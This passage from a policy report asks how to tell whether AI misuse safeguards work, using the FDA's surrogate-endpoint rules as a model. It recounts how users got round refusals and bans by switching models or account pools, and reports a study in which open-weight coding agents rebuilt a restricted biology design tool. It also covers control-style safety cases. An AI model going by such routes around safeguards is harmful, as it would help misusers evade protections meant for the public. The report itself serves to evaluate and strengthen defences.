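In a similar case from OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI had already noted in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who used several models. Some users also prepare for a ban. A consultant in Mali built a national surveillance system with Claude's help but ran it on local models, so closing the account did not affect the finished system.

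Displacement does not always cancel a safeguard's benefit. If Anthropic is right about the bird flu researcher, the classifiers moved the work to a model that could do little more than clerical tasks. As in the invented example of the surrogate paradox, the quality of the alternative matters as much as the number of people who switch to it. Some people also stay when they could switch. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, likely based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American technology policy. OpenAI could not tell why they used it when Chinese open-weight models were available to them. People who switch can also be sent back to the model they left without knowing it. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days.

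A newer worry is that people will build restricted tools themselves. Some developers restrict access to specialised biology tools, such as programs that design molecules, by publishing a paper but not the code or the trained model. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents (models that write and run software on their own) could help people get around such restrictions.

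The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio tested part of this in October 2026. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave four agents the training data for a biology tool, either the abstract or the full text of its paper, and 12 hours on one graphics processor without internet access. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure:

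| Tool | Is the original public? | Average scores with the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule designer (name withheld) | No | 99 to 101% for all four agents |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Yes | 77 to 110% |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | 23% for Claude Opus 5; GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% by copying known structures |

The first row matters most for displacement. Two of the four agents run on open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, and both matched the closed tool even when they had only the abstract. An attempt cost about $13 on average. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but someone could still get it done with either of the open-weight agents.

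But the test conditions favored the agents. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data, which a cautious developer could withhold along with the code. They tested only selected functions, and they judged the molecule designer by whether its molecules were chemically valid, a measure on which it was hard to do badly. Every agent that really tried to build the most complex tool failed. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says that restricting access to a closed tool may not prevent misuse if people can rebuild it from limited public information. The experiment shows that this is possible for a simple tool, but no published case shows an attacker doing it.

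### Field designs that could show cause

All of this evidence comes from cases that investigators happened to find, with no comparison group. Developers could get better evidence without running a trial with volunteers, because they decide when and where each safeguard starts.

**Staggered introduction** is the method closest to an experiment. A developer divides accounts into, say, eight groups and switches on a new safeguard for one more group every two weeks, in random order. Each week some groups have the safeguard and others don't, so a holiday or a new hacking tool affects both alike. If the safeguard is a classifier, it can run silently on the remaining groups, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they tested theirs on live traffic, so that investigators look equally hard for misuse in every group.

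This is difficult because one operator may hold accounts in every group. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A developer would therefore have to assign each network of linked accounts to a single group, and would miss some links. Deliberately delaying a safeguard that blocks help with a pandemic virus is also hard to defend, though a delay is easier to defend for scams or when the developer lacks the capacity to switch everything on at once.

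An **interrupted time series** needs no groups. The analyst counts misuse every week for a long period before and after the safeguard starts, then fits

count in week t = a + b t + c D + d D (t − t₀),

where t₀ is the week it starts and D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The first two terms continue the old trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. A negative c with a positive d would suggest that the safeguard worked at first and that attackers then adapted. The design fails if something else changes in the same week, and Anthropic often strengthens its detectors and its safeguards together after an investigation.

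Adding **a harm area that the safeguard does not touch** helps with this. Suppose a developer introduces a cyber classifier and counts the conversations in which its model gave harmful help:

| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Scams | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |

Cyber misuse fell by 40 percent after the classifier was introduced, but scams fell by 10 percent with no new safeguard, perhaps because the company lost users. Dividing 0.60 by 0.90 gives 0.67, so the classifier itself reduced cyber misuse by about a third. This assumes that both kinds of misuse would otherwise have changed by the same proportion, which the analyst can check using data from the months before the classifier was introduced. It also assumes that hackers who encounter the classifier do not switch to scams.

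All three designs count misuse on one company's service, so a user who moves to another service would be counted as a reduction in misuse. **Pooled reporting** across companies would correct this. If 60 of 100 hackers leave company A after it adds a safeguard and 40 of them move to company B, company A's count falls by 60 but the industry's total falls by only 20. To measure that total, companies would have to match users across services and publish the same counts, along with the number of active users and the detector behind each count. They already share leads on particular cases. When the studio with the dating personas used several companies' models for different jobs, Anthropic passed the details to the other companies. Pooled reporting would still miss misuse of privately run open-weight models, which is visible only to people who investigate from the victim's side, as Mandiant does.

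A field study could also treat each introduction of a safeguard as a trial. The change in the refusal rate and the change in misuse together give one point on the graph that trial-level validation requires. The published threat reports do not present these two changes together.

### What incident-reporting laws could add

Companies choose which cases to include in voluntary reports, but two state laws take away some of that choice. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to do so within 72 hours. If several companies have to report the same kind of event, outsiders can add up the reports, and a company cannot leave out an incident because it is embarrassing or dull. California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised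 annual summaries from 2027.

The drawback is that the laws define incidents narrowly. California's law, SB 53, covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and some cases of models deceiving their developers. Neither the five biology cases nor the banning of a scammer would seem to qualify. The laws should therefore produce very few misuse reports, perhaps none for years, and counts of zero cannot show whether a safeguard works.

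Reports of misuse would be useful as data only if they included near misses, such as a blocked project that investigators judged serious, and the number of users they came from. A confidential register could hold the details. Even then, a rule that rewards companies for low counts would also give them a reason not to look for misuse.

### From frequent misuse to rare misuse

Fraud and hacking are common enough for these designs to work. A company that sees hundreds of scam operations a year can find out fairly soon whether a safeguard has halved them. It would have to wait decades for the same evidence on biological attacks, so it needs to know how much of what it learns from scammers applies to someone trying to start an epidemic.

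Some of the evidence from scammers might also apply to lone attackers. How soon banned users return, what share of refused users try another model, and how often detectors miss a project split across many conversations all affect the number of attempts in the harm equation and how long an attacker can keep getting help. But scammers come back after a ban because they run businesses, with staff, accounts bought in bulk, and income lost every day they are offline. A lone attacker might give up after one ban, or might have been careful enough never to attract one, and it is hard to say which is more likely.

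The chance of success carries over much less well from one kind of misuse to another. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. An influence operation is limited by its audience, while a novice in a laboratory may be held back by a bad plan or contaminated cells. A safeguard that has no effect on an operation's audience could still affect whether the novice succeeds.

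Even the biology records are of limited use for some purposes, because all five cases involve trained scientists, most of them with institutional backing. Anthropic built its classifier mainly to keep known catastrophic weapons out of the hands of novices. The cases therefore provide some evidence about how professionals get around a safeguard, but almost none about novices.

Measuring the same kind of safeguard in several frequent harm areas with very different users would make the extrapolation less of a guess. If a new classifier cut misuse by about 40 percent among scammers, hackers and propagandists alike, a similar reduction among would-be bioterrorists would be a reasonable first estimate. If it cut scams by 5 percent and hacking by 60 percent, the average would be no basis for estimating its effect on bioterrorists.

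## Deciding what a metric may be used to claim

No developer has published the series of trials that would validate a removal metric. New models keep coming out, so developers and governments have to decide now how much weight to give scores whose link to misuse is unproven. Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades, and their rules allow a surrogate measure to count as evidence before anyone has fully validated it.

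### Three grades of surrogate

The FDA sorts surrogates into three grades. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale, from biology or population studies, but too little clinical data. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that changing it brings a specific benefit. An NIH glossary gives uric acid as a validated surrogate for gout symptoms.

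Each grade holds only for a stated context of use. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the disease, the patients and the drug's mechanism beside every surrogate, and warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one setting will be accepted in another. In Fabry disease, for example, a fatty substance builds up in the kidneys. Clearing it can support full approval of a drug that replaces the missing enzyme, but reducing it supports only provisional approval of a drug that helps the patient's own enzyme work, although the two entries also use different scoring systems.

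The FDA has an even more useful rule for bone density. It accepts bone density as the main evidence for an osteoporosis drug in men, but only after the drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. This guards against drugs like sodium fluoride, which made bones denser but brittle. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer rely on an unlearning score for a new model only after trials with an earlier model had shown that the same method reduced what people could achieve with it.

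### Provisional approval and withdrawal

The FDA's provisional route is called accelerated approval. The agency's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) explains the current law. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company may rely on a reasonably likely surrogate, or on a clinical benefit that appears earlier than an effect on survival or irreversible illness. It must then run a confirmatory trial to check that the expected benefit is real.

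Companies were often slow to run confirmatory trials. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”*, some trials had no final protocol or no patients more than a year after approval, and Congress tightened the rules in 2022. The FDA must now set conditions for the trial by the day it approves the drug, and can require the trial to start before approval. Companies report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes it. The drug's label must describe any uncertainty about the drug's benefits.

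The FDA can use a fast procedure to withdraw approval on any of four grounds: the company does not pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence undermines the case for the drug's safety or effectiveness, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. Policy may become stricter, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that in its latest draft the agency prefers clinical endpoints when feasible and treats surrogates as an alternative.

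The lung cancer drug Zepzelca shows how long a provisional approval can last. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The evidence was how often tumours shrank, and for how long, in a study of 105 patients (The ASCO Post, *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Lurbinectedin for Metastatic SCLC*). Half a year later, the drug failed in a randomised trial (Fierce Pharma, *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer*).

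A law firm then petitioned the FDA to withdraw the approval. The agency refused, pointing out in its letter that the failed trial had used a different dosage, in combination with another drug (FDAnews, *FDA Turns Down Withdrawal Petition for Lung Cancer Drug Approval*). The drug stayed on sale pending two more trials (Pink Sheet, *Failed Confirmatory Trial Won’t Force Withdrawal Of Zepzelca’s Accelerated Approval*).

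Results from one of these trials, with 724 patients, came out in June 2026. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Severe side effects were less common with Zepzelca (35 percent compared with 64.4 percent), but patients taking it did not live longer. The FDA withdrew the approval on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it, but kept Zepzelca's approval for a different use, which a separate trial supports.

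The FDA had a reasonable argument for discounting the failed trial, but an AI developer could make the same argument about any failed trial, because any trial with people will have tested an older model or a slightly different safeguard by the time its results appear. Provisional acceptance of an AI metric would therefore need a rule, written in advance, about which results would end it.

The FDA also says that companies should not use this route if a confirmatory trial would be infeasible. Read strictly, this would rule out every AI metric for biology, because a trial that counts biological attacks is infeasible. However, a trial could measure how well people perform planning or laboratory tasks, and this could serve as the confirmatory trial even though its outcome is itself a surrogate.

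### Five criteria for relying on a surrogate

Biostatisticians can use five criteria to decide whether to rely on a surrogate in a new trial. Two are statistical and use a line fitted to the results of earlier trials. The line is forced through zero, so it predicts that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate will have no effect on the outcome. The other three criteria concern how the treatment works and what happens afterwards.

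Predicting an outcome from a surrogate adds uncertainty, so a trial that relies on the surrogate needs more participants than one that observes the outcome. Investigators might accept needing 1.6 times as many participants to get an answer years sooner.

A benchmark needs no participants, so the equivalent question for AI is how large a trial with people would have to be to give an equally precise answer. In the invented example of eight pairs of models, results from the seven pairs that used data filtering predict the fall in uplift for a new pair about as precisely as a trial with 1,700 people in each group. Including pair H, whose unlearning method mostly disrupted multiple-choice answers, reduces that to about 125 people per group. Nobody can calculate this figure for real unlearning scores and refusal rates, because the earlier trials it depends on do not exist.

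**Clearly separated predictions.** The measure here is

prediction separation = (range of predicted effects across earlier trials) / (width of the 95 percent prediction band at the middle of the graph),

and it should be above 1. In the invented example, the predictions for the seven filtered pairs cover a range of 15.5 points and the band is 7.9 points wide, which gives 2.0. With pair H included, the result is 0.5, so the score could not reliably distinguish the weakest method from the strongest. Again, real unlearning scores and refusal rates lack the necessary data.

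Earlier trials are a poor guide to a treatment that works by a different mechanism, and earlier validation of an unlearning score is a poor guide once a developer changes methods. Data filtering leaves a model able to use hazardous facts that a user supplies, while circuit breaking often doesn't, so two models with the same score can give that user different amounts of help. A refusal rate can combine trained refusals with the decisions of a separate filter, and the mixture can change without notice, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did between May and July 2026.

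**Similar treatment afterwards.** A cancer patient whose tumour starts growing again usually switches drugs. If a much better second drug becomes available, tumour growth no longer predicts survival as it did in earlier trials. Similarly, people who get a useless answer or a refusal from a model may find the missing fact in a paper, or take the question to another model, as the chikungunya researchers did. Both metrics do badly on this criterion because these alternatives keep improving. The refusal rate probably does worse, since people who get a refusal know immediately that they need to look elsewhere, while those who get a confused answer may waste time on it first.

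A surrogate metric is more suitable when there is little risk of harm later on, because an early measurement cannot detect harm that appears afterwards. For an open-weight model, the main danger is that someone restores the unlearned knowledge after the developer has published the score. For refusals, it is that someone finds a jailbreak and shares it. Both kinds of safeguard can also hinder defenders, and that harm may become visible only in an emergency. Developers of hosted models can limit these risks by monitoring use and correcting mistakes.

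Neither metric meets the two statistical criteria, and both have problems with the other three, so they rank as candidates on the FDA's scale. An unlearning score could come close to "reasonably likely" in the narrow case of a hosted model that fails in every question format, relearns slowly and cannot use the facts when someone supplies them. A refusal rate is further from that level because people can adapt to refusals so easily.

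Medicine itself often falls short of these standards. ISPOR's *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* found that few submissions to the bodies that assess new treatments rigorously validated their surrogates.

### Grading the evidence with points

*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) scores each evaluation of a surrogate. The score combines a letter, A or B, for the source of the data with points for criteria including consistent definitions (up to 3), the number of trials (up to 4), the individual-level association (up to 2) and the trial-level association (up to 8).

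The framework's first test covered 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning, consistently did well, with scores of at least A18 and a median trial-level R-squared of 0.92. Progression-free survival in advanced disease scored between B6 and A15, with a median R-squared of 0.55. That median matches the R-squared for the ten earlier colorectal trials when their one extreme result is excluded, so the R-squared of 0.98 for all ten now looks unusual.

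A points system would let AI researchers record partial progress, such as five good trials where there had been none. But because points for different criteria add up, a surrogate could earn 12 points for consistent patients, consistent definitions, many trials and a good individual-level association, and still have no trial-level association. An AI version should set a minimum for the trial-level association, whatever the total.

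### What each metric can support today

Mahato matched each result in a single study with the strongest claim it allowed. The same can be done for the main kinds of evidence about capability removal:

| Metric | Claim it can support now | Claim it cannot support | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in WMDP score | The altered model gets fewer of these questions right | People who intend harm will achieve less with it | Trials with people, using many pairs of original and altered models |
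| Resistance to relearning | The attacks tried, with the data and computing power used, did not restore the score | Nobody can restore the knowledge, or losing it prevents misuse | Stronger and more varied attacks, and trials with people who use the retrained model |
| Refusal rate | The system declined this share of these requests on this date | People cannot get the help by persisting or going elsewhere | Trials in which people can rephrase requests and switch models |
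| Uplift on computer tasks | A model helped these participants with these tasks; with a third group, a safeguard reduced that help | Fewer people could do the laboratory work | Larger three-group trials, then laboratory trials of the same models |
| Uplift in the laboratory | A given model's effect on novices doing harmless tasks lies within a certain range | A safeguard removes uplift, or newer models give no more | A group with a safeguarded model, and repeats with current models |
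| Field records | Investigators found at least these cases, and some users got round safeguards in these ways | A safeguard reduced total misuse | Staggered introductions, unchanged detectors and counts pooled across companies |

The claims in the second column are modest but useful, and Beam's refusal rate supports one. Reflection AI's conclusion about novice uplift belongs in the third column until a larger trial supports it.

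Adding more metrics of the same kind does not move a claim from the third column to the second. Low scores in five question formats are good evidence of lost knowledge, but none of those tests involves a person trying to do something, so a sixth format would not help support the claim about misuse.

### Why acceptance should expire

The FDA updates its table of surrogates every six months. It stops accepting a surrogate for a given use if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit. AI metrics need at least as much review, because what links a score to misuse changes faster than human biology does.

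Acceptance of a metric as evidence of reduced misuse should be temporary, partly because models and tools change. Unlearning might achieve nothing with a model whose advice is too poor to help, but a good deal with its successor. New tools, such as web search and coding agents, might also change how much it achieves. A sensible acceptance would name the removal method, the kind of user and the available alternatives, and would expire on a fixed date or as soon as one of these changed substantially.

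The score can also lose its meaning because developers start trying to improve it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an unlearned model and releases the one with the largest fall in its benchmark score. Each fall has two parts: knowledge that the model has really lost, and disruption that affects only the test format. In this invented example, the parts are independent and normally distributed:

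| | Typical variation in knowledge lost | Typical variation in format disruption | Best version's advantage in score | Part of that advantage due to lost knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score counts | 5 points | 5 points | 13 points | 6.6 points |
| After developers look for ways to lower it | 5 points | 15 points | 30 points | 3.0 points |

Typical variation is the standard deviation, and the advantage is the expected gap between the best version and the average one. In the second row, developers have tried methods that vary more in how much they disrupt the format. The winning score looks more than twice as good, but the winning model has lost less knowledge than in the first row. This can happen without any cheating, simply because developers choose the version with the best score.

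Drug companies also select compounds that score well on surrogate measures, but each candidate drug takes years to develop, while an AI developer can score many versions of a model very quickly.

Developers can slow this decline by keeping some tests away from the people who train the models. Clymer and colleagues apply this idea to safeguards. Their hypothetical developer does not train on the testers' successful attacks, except through the same patching process that would operate after release, because the safeguards might otherwise learn to stop only those testers. An outside body could also hold questions in formats that developers have never seen and replace them after each use.

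### Metrics in release decisions

Company safety frameworks typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Before a release, hazard tests therefore help the company decide whether the model needs those safeguards, and safeguard tests help it decide whether they are good enough.

Each decision can rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm. A control case is an argument that safeguards prevent people from misusing the model even though it has that capability.

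Unlearning blurs this distinction. A developer could apply it to a dangerous model, run the usual hazard test, get a low score and present an inability case. That would use the hazard test to measure removal, and nobody has validated it for that purpose. It would be safer to treat the unlearned model as a dangerous model with a safeguard, and to ask for evidence about the safeguard.

Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed example of a control case. In it, the developer claims that the model does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Three further claims support this: the model adds to the risk only by helping novices along one known route, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place.

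The calculation uses the time paid testers take to get answers, not a refusal rate. Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's answer. Constant account bans would stop the testers from finding other weaknesses, so the developer tests bans separately and adds the delay a ban would cause.

The case also covers what happens after release. Testers keep looking for weaknesses and watch for jailbreaks that other people share or sell. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects.

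This resembles accelerated approval with a faster route to withdrawal. It works only if the developer can restrict access, which rules out open-weight models, and only if the harm takes a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify for attacks that need only a few requests.

They also call their calculation a "toy model", but a three-group trial that recorded progress every hour could test it. The calculation assumes that safeguards only delay people. If getting round the safeguards takes four hours in total, people who have spent 16 hours with the safeguarded model should do about as well as people who have spent 12 hours with the original. If the safeguarded group did much better than predicted, perhaps because participants found the answers elsewhere, the safety case would be overstated.

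### Trusting a metric too early or waiting too long

A developer that trusts a bad metric may release a dangerous model with too little protection, but waiting for proof may hold back a useful model for a year or more even though its safeguard works.

Whether a metric can justify releasing a model without a trial depends on the harm at stake. Suppose that waiting for a trial would lose 1 unit of benefit, and that releasing the model because of a misleading score would do 50 units of harm. Releasing it without the trial is then worthwhile only if the chance that the score is misleading is below 2 percent. If the mistake would do 5 units of harm, the limit is 20 percent. Scams and minor hacking may be closer to the 5-unit case. For help with a pandemic virus, the ratio of harm to lost benefit could be far higher than 50, and there is no evidence that any current metric is misleading so rarely.

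There is still a good case for provisional acceptance. Laboratory trials are so slow that their results describe models people have already stopped using. Regulators provisionally used viral load to approve HIV drugs, which is a good precedent. Delay also harms security, because defenders go without a better model and some users may turn to less careful developers. Clymer and colleagues add that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

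The case for waiting is that provisional decisions are hard to reverse. Zepzelca kept its approval for more than five years after its first failed trial, even though the regulator had the legal power to withdraw it. AI developers mostly judge their own evidence, and a developer that has already released a model has little reason to pay for a trial that might show the safeguard doesn't work. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't withdraw it at all.

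Part of this disagreement goes away if developers decide separately whether to use a safeguard and whether to release a more dangerous model because of it. Because a safeguard is less likely than a heart drug to do direct harm, a developer can reasonably switch on a classifier for pandemic viruses based on weak evidence, as long as it monitors how much the classifier hinders legitimate users. The developer needs far better evidence to justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without the classifier.

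That evidence should also be stronger when the safeguard is less plausible to begin with. The FDA takes this view of drugs in its latest draft. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency would sometimes accept weaker statistical results than usual, but warns that even the usual standard may be too lax for a treatment that was unlikely to work. By that reasoning, a method known to disrupt multiple-choice answers should face a stricter test than data filtering, which keeps most of the hazardous material out of the model from the start.

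For a hosted model, provisional acceptance seems defensible if the developer commits to a date for a trial with people, says in advance what result would count as failure, and can restrict access within weeks. For an open-weight model whose unsafeguarded version would substantially help novices to build a mass-casualty weapon, the trial should come before the release. The strongest objection is that an equally capable open model may already be available, in which case delaying the release would protect hardly anyone. A developer that relies on this objection should have to show, through the same kind of trial, that people can do as much with the existing model.
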